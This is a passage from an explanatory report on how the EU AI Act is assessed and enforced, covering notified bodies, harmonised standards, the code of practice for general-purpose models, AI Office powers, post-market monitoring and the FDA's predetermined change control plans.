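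The Digital Omnibus eases approval for regulated products by letting notified bodies that already work under the product laws assess the AI requirements too, provided their existing designation included a check of their independence and AI expertise. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to one recital, their interim power lasts 18 months, which would end it about six months before the duties for these products begin. The article itself sets only a deadline for applying, so it is unclear whether a body that applied in time but is still waiting for designation could certify a device in August 2028.

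Team-NB expects bottlenecks and a "failed implementation" for medical devices if current policies continue. In October 2025, it had already warned of a shortage of assessors (Taylor, 2025). Team-NB has a stake in the forecast because its members would benefit from a quicker and simpler designation process, but the dates support its concern.

### Release without a completed assessment

Article 46 lets a market surveillance authority authorise a particular high-risk system in its own country before the conformity assessment is finished. The authority can do this only for exceptional reasons of public security or the protection of life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructure assets. The authorisation lasts only while the assessment continues.

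A provider excused from the procedure must still comply with the controls. The authority must itself conclude that the system meets the requirements and inform the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within 15 days, the authorisation stands. If one does, the Commission decides whether the authorisation was justified.

In an urgent case, such as an imminent threat to life, police and civil protection authorities may start using a system first and request authorisation during or after its use. After a bombing, for example, police might run a new face-matching system on recorded footage. If authorisation is refused, they must stop using the system at once and discard all its results, though this can't fully undo an arrest they have already made on the basis of a match.

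For AI in regulated products, only the exceptions in the product's own law apply. Article 46 also can't generally solve a shortage of notified bodies, because it requires an exceptional public need for the specific system. A shop that wanted emotion recognition to study its customers would be very unlikely to qualify.

### A self-assessment in practice

The duties haven't started, so nobody can yet compare real self-assessments with outside ones. The nearest evidence is a small trial in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026), which assessed a system that reads emotions from faces. The system came from an art installation in which a film changes according to the viewer's expression.

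They used a questionnaire from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, that covers six aspects of trustworthy AI. The original software was no longer in development, so they rebuilt it, assessed it, improved it and reassessed it. They examined only reliability and fairness because they lacked the time to cover other aspects with a similar level of risk.

The first version sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise with about 54% accuracy. Testing then showed that, despite this accuracy, the model assigned its predictions an average probability of only about 27%, barely above the 25% each emotion would get from an even split. The training images also lacked demographic labels, so nobody could check whether the system worked equally well for different groups.

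| Measure | First version | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54% | 68% |
| Average confidence | 27% | 79% |
| Accuracy by gender | Not measured | 70% for women, 66% for men |
| Accuracy by race | Not measured | About 70% for white, 67% for Asian and 62% for Black people |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 or over | Not measured | 46% |

Autischer and colleagues concluded that the improved version passed on both aspects. The assessment led them to collect better data and fix faults they might otherwise have missed. It shows the value of testing, because internal control mainly has the provider check its own documentation. Article 9 also requires tests, but the provider chooses the measures.

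The result also shows the weakness of assessing one's own work. Accuracy for people over 70 was well below the 60% minimum that the researchers set for the whole system. They accepted this because they couldn't find more training images and older people weren't the installation's main audience, though they said that other uses would require a solution. An outside assessor might have accepted the same explanation, or might have insisted on a warning or an age limit. The first model was also far less confident than its accuracy justified, and the researchers counted the improved model's higher confidence simply as progress, even though that model appears to be overconfident, with 79% confidence and 68% accuracy.

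The trial covered only one system and had no outside assessor for comparison. Autischer and colleagues acknowledge that it was not a legal conformity assessment, because the questionnaire is not a harmonised standard. Emotion recognition falls under biometrics, so a company selling this system under the high-risk rules would currently have to use a notified body.

### The PIP breast implants

Outside assessment has failed too. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold CE-marked breast implants to several hundred thousand women and filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel described in its approved documents. PIP's notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, had assessed PIP's quality system and visited the manufacturer eight times between 1998 and 2008, but had never examined PIP's business records or ordered tests of the implants. French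 inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the silicone. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* that notified bodies had no general duty under the law of the time to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine business records. They did have to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply. The Court left compensation to national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim, although in another PIP case in 2020 it accepted that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

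PIP deceived its assessor, which shows the limits of relying on what a manufacturer chooses to present. The case doesn't show that outside assessment is useless, because PIP would have been unlikely to report itself under internal control. Lawmakers responded with stricter rules for medical devices, including unannounced audits at least once every five years. Those rules also apply to AI medical devices. Annex VII of the AI Act, which applies to biometrics, requires periodic audits but doesn't say they must be unannounced.

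An AI provider could attempt a similar fraud by submitting one version of a model and selling another. In some ways this would be easier to detect than the wrong silicone, because checking silicone requires cutting open an implant, whereas the notified body could buy access to the AI product, rerun the tests and compare the results. But the notified body would have to decide to do so, and the provider would be paying for its time.

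### Delays under the Medical Device Regulation

The Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which tightened the rules after the scandal, required notified bodies to obtain new designations, and few had done so when the regulation began to apply in May 2021. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) reports 18 designated bodies in 2020, 25 in 2021 and 42 in 2023. Manufacturers could not get certificates in time, and in 2023 lawmakers postponed the deadlines for many older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028.

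By the end of 2025, 41 bodies had issued 17,260 certificates under the regulation and its counterpart for diagnostic tests. Two had issued more than 1,000 each, while 33 had issued fewer than 300. The number of designated bodies is therefore a poor measure of capacity, because a few large ones may handle most of the certification.

More recently the problem has partly reversed. *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*, published by RAPS, a professional association for regulatory specialists, reports that notified bodies cut their in-house assessment staff by 8% and their subcontractors by 21%. Team-NB said its members had to lay people off in 2025 to keep operating. Postponed deadlines may have contributed, since they let manufacturers delay their applications. The AI Act could produce the same pattern, because companies have little reason to train AI assessors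 while the start date keeps moving and too little time once it is near.

Patients can also suffer when certification is slow or expensive. RAPS cites a study in which more than half of medical device companies in the EU had reduced their product ranges in response to the rules. The figure doesn't separate the cost of certification from that of the other new requirements, or useful products from unneeded ones. Still, it suggests that more outside assessment may not always make people safer.

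### Self-assessment or outside assessment

The AI Act's lawmakers chose internal control partly because outside assessors lacked capacity. According to Recital 125, professional certifiers had little experience with AI outside regulated products, so outside assessment should remain limited at least in the initial phase. This was realistic, since there were no designated notified bodies in early 2026. If every hiring tool and credit score needed a certificate by December 2027, many providers would have to stop selling or lawmakers would have to postpone the rules again.

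However, that choice partly caused the shortage. Testing companies invest where the law creates customers. DEKRA, for example, sought accreditation for biometrics, the only Annex III area where the Act can make a notified body compulsory. Phasing in a requirement one use at a time might build the missing capacity.

Supporters of self-assessment can also argue that the provider knows its system best. It has the training data, the engineers and the failed experiments, while an outside assessor has to learn about the system from a file. Annex VII is meant to reduce this disadvantage by giving the outside assessor access to data, tests and, if necessary, the model. But a provider that has announced a launch date has a reason not to look for faults, because it loses money if its assessment goes badly. The people harmed by a lenient assessment, such as rejected job applicants, take no part in it.

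A notified body also has a conflict of interest, because the provider chooses and pays it. Experiments with auditors in other industries suggest that such arrangements can affect what they report. But this conflict is less serious than that of a provider assessing itself, because a notified body can lose its designation and with it all its customers, whereas a provider that assesses itself badly risks a fine only if a market surveillance authority finds out. Member states have been slow to set up those authorities, so outside assessment seems better wherever mistakes are serious and the victims are unlikely to notice them.

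That case doesn't extend to every high-risk system, and the Act lets the Commission be selective. Under Article 43(6), it can apply the notified-body procedure, "or parts thereof", to the other seven areas of Annex III. For instance, it could have notified bodies test credit-scoring systems for discrimination while providers assessed the rest themselves. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have enough staff. It will have little evidence on the first point unless authorities request a sample of self-assessments and repeat the tests.

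## Who writes the technical detail in the EU: standards and codes of practice

Assessors need specific criteria to judge a high-risk system, but the AI Act mostly uses phrases such as "appropriate" accuracy and "acceptable" remaining risk. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and 300 of the men and 200 of the women are qualified. The hiring software shortlists 240 of the qualified men, 160 of the qualified women and nobody else. It finds 80% of the qualified applicants of each sex, so by that measure it treats them equally. But it shortlists 24% of all the men and 16% of all the women. The Act doesn't specify which measure counts or how large a gap is tolerable, so somebody else has to decide.

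Two kinds of document could narrow these choices. For high-risk systems, private standards organisations write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. For general-purpose models, experts chosen by the Commission's AI Office wrote a code of practice. Companies aren't legally required to follow either, but they gain legal advantages if they do.

### From request to citation

Since 1985, the EU has limited product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards. The European Commission described the procedure for AI in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

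The Commission starts by sending a request to a recognised standards organisation. For AI it chose CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies whose members are national standards organisations. It sent the first request in 2023, before the Act was adopted, and an amended one in 2025. The request covers the controls for high-risk systems, the provider's quality management system and conformity assessment.

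CEN and CENELEC gave the drafting to a joint committee, JTC 21, which they had set up in 2021. National standards organisations send experts to it. Seven Commission officials follow its work as observers. They explain the law and point out problems, but they have no vote and don't write the text.

A finished draft goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national standards organisation. The members of CEN and CENELEC then hold a formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains how the two bodies shortened this procedure in October 2025. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. According to Nannini and colleagues, these drafts can go straight to publication if the enquiry vote is positive. That saves time, but members lose a separate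 vote on the revised text.

The Commission then assesses the standard, using its own staff instead of the outside consultants it often hires for this. Under their checklist, a standard should, among other things, leave no room for arbitrary choices and have reproducible tests. A dozen officials tried the checklist on all the drafts in February 2025 and found several problems, including with the level of detail of the technical requirements. The Commission can refuse a standard that falls short of the law, but says it has no power to interfere in the technical content of one that meets the law.

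If the Commission is satisfied, it adopts a decision and cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. A provider that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means that a market surveillance authority must assume the system meets the requirements the standard covers unless it can show otherwise. Without a cited standard, the provider must itself show that its system meets the requirements. Parliament or a member state can still object after citation, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

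Only the Commission's own substitute for standards gives a provider of a high-risk system quite the same protection as the standards themselves. In *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, Ahern (2025) points out that a company gets no presumption of conformity from completing a sandbox, a scheme in which it tests a system under a regulator's supervision. The company can therefore gain more legal certainty from a privately written standard than from months of work with the authority that will later inspect it.

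### The Commission's fallback

Article 41 lets the Commission write the technical rules itself, as "common specifications". These give the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard. The Commission may adopt them only if the standards organisations refused its request, missed the deadline, departed from the request or paid too little attention to fundamental rights. There must also be no cited standard on the subject, and none expected within a reasonable period. If a standard follows, the Commission must repeal the specifications that overlap with it.

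The first condition is easy to meet, because most of the AI standards are late. The second gives the European Commission a reason to keep waiting as long as CEN and CENELEC promise to deliver soon. In February 2026 the Commission said it was not planning common specifications, but would reconsider if the finished standards failed its assessment. Meanwhile, it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Guidance is quicker to produce, but a provider that follows it gets no presumption of conformity.

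### Which standards are ready

The first request set a deadline of April 2025 and the second moved it to August 2026, according to a timeline from the Council of the EU. CEN and CENELEC later aimed for the last quarter of 2026. The delay was one reason lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties.

One standard, EN 18286 on quality management, has completed the whole procedure. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it. The other entries below come from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities. The letters "pr" mark a draft.

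| Subject | Article of the AI Act | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | Cited in October 2026 |
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | Draft in July 2026 |
| Data quality; bias | 10 | prEN 18284; prEN 18283 | Drafts in July 2026 |
| Logs | 12 | prEN 18229-1 | Draft in July 2026 |
| Information for deployers | 13 | prEN 18229-2 | Draft in July 2026 |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 | Draft in July 2026 |
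| Accuracy of computer vision | 15 | prEN 18281 | Draft in July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | Draft in July 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 | Draft in July 2026 |

No second citation appears to have followed by early December. So the only cited standard covers how a provider organises its work, and none covers any of the seven controls on the system itself.

### What EN 18286 leaves open

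Article 17 of the AI Act lists what a provider's quality management system must cover, including data management and incident reporting, and requires the provider to make clear who is responsible for each part. EN 18286 turns this list into requirements that an auditor can check. BSI (2026), the British standards organisation, explains that the standard's structure follows Article 17 instead of the usual pattern for management standards. Companies had hoped to reuse ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but the European Commission found it unsuitable because "risk" has a different meaning there than in the AI Act. International management standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's objectives, whereas the AI Act is concerned with harm to people, so a company could manage risks to its objectives well and still use a hiring system that rejects qualified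 women.

To follow EN 18286, a provider of hiring software needs a procedure for testing the software, a person responsible for the testing and records of the results. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard's benefits in terms of governance, control over the life cycle, documentation and consistency. The standard applies to every sector, so it could hardly set a maximum gap between the shortlisting rates of men and women. The provider decides whether a gap of eight percentage points, for example, is too large. An auditor can check that the provider set a limit, tested the software against it and recorded who approved the result.

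The standards on risk management and bias might go further, but there are reasons to doubt that they will set many limits. They too have to work for uses as different as credit scores, exam marking and border control. According to Nannini and colleagues, the draft on risk management requires providers to consider how autonomous and adaptive a system is when they identify its risks, but that requirement sets no level of risk at which a provider must stop. The Commission's checklist calls for objectively verifiable tests, but also for standards that avoid interpreting legal requirements, and it is hard to write a test for "acceptable" bias without interpreting the word.

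### The objection that private bodies are making law

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman about this arrangement in 2025. The case against the arrangement depends on four premises.

In *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14) in 2016, the Court of Justice largely accepted that a cited standard is a form of law. An Irish builder had sued a supplier over stone that made the floors of a Dublin youth centre crack, and their contract referred to a standard based on a European harmonised one. The Court held that it could interpret a cited harmonised standard because the standard formed part of EU law, stressing that the Commission had started, monitored and approved the work on it. The Court also held that the presumption attached to the standard did not bind an Irish court deciding whether the supplier had broken its contract,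 so following a standard doesn't protect a company from every lawsuit.

The second premise is that the people who write this law are private and largely anonymous. CEN and CENELEC don't release working documents to outsiders, and their code of conduct limits what participants may reveal about each other's identities and employers. The European Commission said it had no record of the experts' affiliations, because the committee's online platform shows only which national organisation appointed each one.

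Third, companies have more influence than the people their products affect. According to the complaint, big technology companies prevail in JTC 21. The Commission disagreed, citing a questionnaire from March 2025 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. This figure is weak evidence because it combines four very different groups, some of the independents may advise companies, and the results are on a platform that requires a login. It also measures only the number of experts, while influence depends partly on who can afford to attend meetings for years. The EU pays the European Trade Union Confederation an average of €366,000 a year for its work on standards in all fields, not just AI.

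Groups outside big business also take part. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group responsible for EN 18286 and the drafts on risk management and conformity assessment. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in all the working groups. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

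The last premise is that AI standards raise questions of fundamental rights. Deciding how much worse a hiring tool may be allowed to work for women than for men is a question of fairness, and technical knowledge gives nobody special authority to answer it. A standard for lift cables is different, because almost everyone wants the same thing from a cable and engineers can say how much weight it must bear. If all four premises hold, private organisations are making political decisions without the openness or accountability of a legislature.

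### How strong the replies are

The Commission replied that the work needs industry's technical knowledge and that companies will be the main users of the standards. It rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. That requirement would exclude every company that provides AI systems.

That is a convincing argument against the conflict-of-interest rule, but the complaint also asked for the experts' affiliations and the consultants' clients to be made public, which would exclude nobody. The Commission answered that disclosure could affect the business model of CEN and CENELEC, which sell their standards. This concern makes sense for a draft, since fewer people may buy a text they have already read for free, but it applies much less to a list of members.

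The case law only partly helps the critics. In *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P), two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for harmonised standards, mainly on toy safety, and the Commission refused because of copyright. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned the refusal, finding an "overriding public interest" in disclosure (Euronews, 2024). A rejected job applicant can therefore ask the Commission for a copy of EN 18286, although shops still sell it.

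The Commission reads the ruling as limited to cited standards, because a draft has no legal effect. It says it must refuse access to minutes and drafts to protect the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, observed in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. The question is therefore open. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) shows that she remained dissatisfied and, on 27 November, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards organisations develop AI standards.

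Elected institutions keep control of the outcome, since the Commission can refuse a standard and Parliament and member states can object to it. This answers the claim that nobody accountable is involved. But these institutions can act only late in the process, and they can't replace a threshold they dislike with a better one. Rejecting the whole standard would leave companies waiting even longer, so with duties due to start in December 2027, the Commission has a strong reason to accept what it receives.

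The objection to private lawmaking also gets weaker as the standards get vaguer. It would clearly apply to a standard that set a maximum gap in shortlisting rates. But EN 18286 mostly regulates procedure, so it leaves most political decisions to the individual provider, which is even less accountable than JTC 21.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them and to have a copyright policy. Providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must also evaluate and secure them, reduce those risks, and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, when no harmonised standard covered them. The Act provides for a code of practice for use until such a standard exists.

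The AI Office chose independent experts, most of them academics, to chair the drafting. They published successive drafts and collected comments from about a thousand participants, including companies, researchers and civil society groups. Model providers also met separately with the chairs. The final code appeared in July 2025, less than a year after the work began, and anyone can read it for free. The public knew who was drafting the code, which is not the case for JTC 21's standards. However, no national organisations voted on the text. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed afterwards that the code was adequate.

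Most leading Western developers signed the code in 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

A company that signs the code can rely on it to demonstrate compliance but, unlike a company that follows a harmonised standard, gets no presumption of conformity. The Commission has said it will concentrate on whether signatories keep to the code, while other companies must explain how they comply by different means and can expect more requests for information. The Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

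The code is more specific than the Act but, like the Act, it leaves the main threshold to the company. Signatories define their own levels of systemic risk, decide which are acceptable and justify the decision to the AI Office. Even the code's organisational rules need interpretation. Commitment 8 requires a company to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is devoted to interpreting this commitment and includes a checklist.

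### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office exercises the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, and these apply to signatories and non-signatories alike.

| Power | When the Commission can use it |
|---|---|
| Request documents and information (Article 91) | To check whether a provider complies |
| Evaluate a model, with access to its source code if necessary (Article 92) | If the information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks; it must consult the AI Board first |
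| Require changes, or have the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93) | Where necessary and appropriate; demands to reduce a systemic risk require serious concerns from an evaluation |
| Impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101) | If the provider deliberately or negligently breaks the rules, gives misleading information, refuses access or ignores a required measure |

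None of these powers requires a provider to get permission before releasing a model. The AI Office can have a dangerous model withdrawn, but it normally has to learn of the danger first, and much of what it knows comes from the provider.

The Office has started with its mildest power, requesting information. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many recent safety incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

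In an open letter, three civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to go further if necessary, up to evaluations, removal from the market and fines. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers themselves declare, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, for example by checking how much computing power a company used and whether its test results are correct. Without that capacity, the Office could show that a company had broken a promise in its published framework, but would struggle to show that the test results behind a release decision were wrong.

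## Controls that continue after release

A provider can follow every standard before release and still have a faulty system a year later. The provider may replace the underlying model, and customers may use the system in ways nobody tested. Even an unchanged system can perform worse when the people it deals with differ from those in its test data.

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) illustrates this with software that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. The software performs well in tests, but then an outbreak of respiratory disease brings in many more older patients. The provider retrains the model overnight for about a month, adds constraints to reduce unfairness between age groups and introduces a new type of explanation. The hospital's engineers also make changes. Accuracy stays stable, but the explanations no longer help doctors talk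 to patients' families. The provider insists that it is still the same system, while many doctors want a full reassessment.

### What providers must monitor and report

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, and to check whether it still meets the seven controls. Much of this data has to come from deployers. The maker of software that reads scans, for example, doesn't normally learn which patients later turned out to have cancer.

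The provider describes its methods in a monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation. The Commission was supposed to set a binding template for this plan by February 2026. The Digital Omnibus replaced the binding template with guidance that includes a template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III duties begin. The Act requires the provider to collect data actively and systematically, so waiting for complaints isn't enough, but the provider largely decides how many deployers to ask and how often.

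Providers must also report each serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The deadlines below run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. They come from *Article 73*, the Future of Life Institute's reproduction of the legal text.

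| Incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" that affects people in several member states | 2 days |

These are the latest deadlines, but the provider must report as soon as it has established that its system probably contributed to the incident, and it may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the report.

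During the investigation, the provider must inform the authority before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. This matters for software that retrains often, because the next update could overwrite the version that made the mistake. The rule covers changes made as part of the investigation, but it is unclear whether it also covers scheduled updates, so a careful provider would keep a copy of every version.

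For medical devices, only breaches of fundamental rights go through Article 73. Deaths and injuries go through the reporting system in medical device law.

The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) opened a consultation on how to apply these rules. The Act's deadline for the finished guidance had passed almost two months earlier. Articles 72 and 73 formally took effect on 2 August 2026, but the rules that define a high-risk system start in December 2027 at the earliest, so providers don't appear to have anything to report yet.

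Incident reporting works best when somebody notices the harm. A doctor may eventually discover that a diagnostic system missed an obvious tumour. But if hiring software shortlists 24% of men and 16% of women, no single rejection looks like an incident, and only someone with the figures for all applicants can see the gap.

### What deployers must do

Under Article 26, a deployer, such as a hospital, must assign trained people with the authority to oversee the system, and must monitor how it works. If the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure the data suit the system's purpose. If it has reason to believe that the system is dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and inform both the provider and the market surveillance authority. After a serious incident, it must tell the provider first and then the authority.

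Deployers also have duties towards the people their systems affect. An employer must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and deployers must tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them. Public bodies and some private deployers, such as banks that score creditworthiness, must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it and update the assessment when circumstances change.

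Providers depend on these reports, but deployers may be reluctant to make them. A hospital that reports a problem may lose a tool it relies on, and may reveal that its staff used the tool on patients it was not intended for.

### What authorities can do

Market surveillance authorities can obtain documents, data sets and source code, monitor systems remotely, and propose joint investigations with the Commission, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. They can access source code only as a last resort, when tests and documents don't settle whether a system complies. Anyone who believes a company has broken the Act can complain to them.

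Under Article 79, an authority that has sufficient reason to consider a system dangerous to health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the system breaks the rules, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days. If the company doesn't comply, the authority can ban the system in its own country. The ban then extends to the other member states unless one of them or the Commission objects within three months, in which case the Commission decides.

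Under Article 82, an authority can order measures against a system that meets every requirement but is still dangerous, so a system can be withdrawn even after completing its conformity assessment.

The Digital Omnibus gives the AI Office similar powers over the systems it supervises. The Office can enter business premises, copy records and seal rooms, with police help if necessary. It can also hire outside experts, recover the cost of enforcement from companies that broke the rules, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. A national authority that suspects a breach in one of these systems can ask the Office to act, but the Office has up to four months to say whether it will, which is long enough for an assistant updated monthly to go through four versions.

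Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can also request a provider's documents, but since July they have had to go through the market surveillance authority. All 27 member states have named such bodies, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, but in a country without a market surveillance authority for the system in question, they have nowhere to send their requests.

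### A diagnostic system retrained each month

Under Article 3(23), a change after release is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the seven controls or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. Ferrario quotes Recital 128, under which the modified system counts as a new AI system and needs a new assessment.

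Suppose a company sells software that marks suspicious spots on adults' chest scans for a radiologist to check, and retrains it each month on new scans. Before release, its notified body accepted a plan for these updates. Under the plan, the model's architecture stays fixed, and the new scans come from three types of scanner. Each version must find at least 90% of the cancers in a set of test scans, and at least 85% of those in patients over 75.

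| Change | New assessment under the AI Act? |
|---|---|
| Monthly retraining within the plan, and the new version passes both tests | No, approved in advance |
| Correcting a spelling mistake on the screen | No, compliance and purpose stay the same |
| Offering the software for children's scans | Yes, the purpose changes |
| Letting the software clear scans that no radiologist sees | Yes, the purpose changes |
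| Replacing the model's architecture | Probably; Recital 128 gives a change of software architecture as an example |
| Adding a fourth type of scanner | Unclear |
| Adding a new type of explanation for radiologists | Unclear |

The fourth scanner is a hard case because the Act's definition of purpose includes the conditions of use in the provider's documents. If the provider listed three scanner types, adding another arguably changes the purpose. If it wrote only "chest scans", the question is whether the new images make the software less accurate. The provider therefore influences the answer when it writes the documents, possibly years before the change. Medical device law has its own rules on changes, which the company must follow even when the AI Act requires nothing new.

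A plan can also permit too much. Suppose it had instead allowed each version's detection rate to be up to half a percentage point lower than the previous version's. After twelve updates, the software could have gone from finding 95% of cancers to finding 89% while passing every test. A fixed minimum detection rate prevents this, but only if the test scans still resemble those of current patients and the company hasn't tuned the model to the test scans.

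A notified body examines the plan for the diagnostic system. The provider of hiring software writes the plan itself, approves it under internal control and later judges whether an update falls within it. Ferrario warns that vague rules may encourage companies to exploit the ambiguity to avoid a costly reassessment.

A company can avoid repeated revalidation by never retraining its model after release. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran, 2025) considers AI that inspects pacemakers, heart valves and similar devices in the factory. It assumes the model stays fixed after release, because existing rules would require full revalidation after any retraining. One common method calculates the number of test items as ln(1 − confidence) / ln(reliability). For 95% confidence that the inspection is right at least 99% of the time, this gives 299 items with no missed defects. A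 factory that makes few defective parts would struggle to repeat this test every month. A fixed model is easier to approve, but it can't adapt when conditions change.

The transitional rules give companies a similar reason to leave older systems unchanged, because a significant redesign would bring them under the high-risk rules even if it made them safer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they are redesigned.

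### When an updated system is still the same one

Ferrario proposes a more precise test, adapted from philosophical work on the identity of human-made objects. An AI system remains the same over time if there is no change in its technical function, the set of requirements it must meet (its "trustworthiness profile"), or how well it meets them overall (its "trustworthiness level"). The level has a few broad bands, such as high, medium and low. Fluctuations within a band don't matter, but a fall from high to medium would be a reason to consider a new assessment.

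The triage system probably became a new system under this test, because the fairness constraints and new explanations changed its profile and nobody had planned them. Its stable accuracy doesn't settle the question, which seems right because doctors had also relied on the explanations.

The overall level is harder to defend. Suppose a system scores 90 out of 100 on each of accuracy, safety and fairness, and an update changes these scores to 96, 93 and 81. The average is still 90, but the system is much less fair. A minimum for each score would prevent this, but someone would have to set the minimums. Ferrario accepts that the weights depend on the context and the designer, and wants providers to declare and justify them. This would make providers' choices easier to inspect, but providers would still make them first. Read literally, the test would also treat a clearly improved system as a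 new one.

Ferrario also points out that, for high-risk systems outside the product laws, the Act has no test for whether two copies in use at the same time count as the same system. The triage provider has sold licences to twelve institutions. If an authority finds a fault at one hospital, it must decide whether to order a correction at the other eleven, where local engineers may have changed the software.

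### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

The FDA reviews planned changes more formally. A law that Congress passed in December 2022 lets it authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another application. A significant change outside the plan has to go through the FDA's ordinary approval routes.

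In its final guidance from December 2024, the FDA asks for three parts in such plans for AI devices. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the scan-reading software.

| Part | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the manufacturer intends to make | Monthly retraining; support for a fourth named scanner |
| Modification protocol | How it will collect data, retrain, test and release each version, including the criteria for passing | Separate test scans, minimum accuracy for each age group, notice to hospitals |
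| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change and of all changes together, and how the protocol controls the risks | Whether adding the scanner makes results worse on the older ones |

The changes must keep the device within its intended use. If a version fails its tests, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. So a plan could cover the fourth scanner, an unclear case in the EU example, but only if the manufacturer thought of it in time and described it precisely.

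The FDA accepted such plans before the 2022 law. In February 2020 it authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, with a plan for future changes. Plans have become more common since, but only a minority of authorised AI devices have one. These authorisations show that manufacturers can write plans the FDA will accept, but there seems to be no public comparison showing whether devices updated under a plan are as safe as those that return for review.

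The EU's exemption for planned changes is based on the same idea. The main difference is that the FDA reviews every plan it authorises, whereas the AI Act lets most Annex III providers approve their own plans. Both approaches work best for narrow changes with measurable results. Ferrario considers it "practically untenable" to anticipate every permissible change, especially in generative AI, where even the intended use may be vague.

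### Could continuous supervision replace prior approval?

If many faults appear only in use, a regulator could arguably skip the assessment before release and monitor the system once it is in use. This would put products on sale sooner and let scarce experts focus on problems that actually occur. The EU already does something close to this for hiring and credit-scoring software, where supervision is the only official check.

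Whether that is enough depends first on access to logs, which authorities can request but do not receive continuously. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short for the scan-reading software, because a patient with a missed tumour may not find out for a year or more.

An order to stop must also work in practice. A provider can take only minutes to switch off software that runs on its own servers. Recalling copies that hospitals have installed and modified is much harder, and withdrawing a tool that a hospital depends on may delay treatment. An order to return to the previous version would often be safer, but the provider can comply only if it has kept that version.

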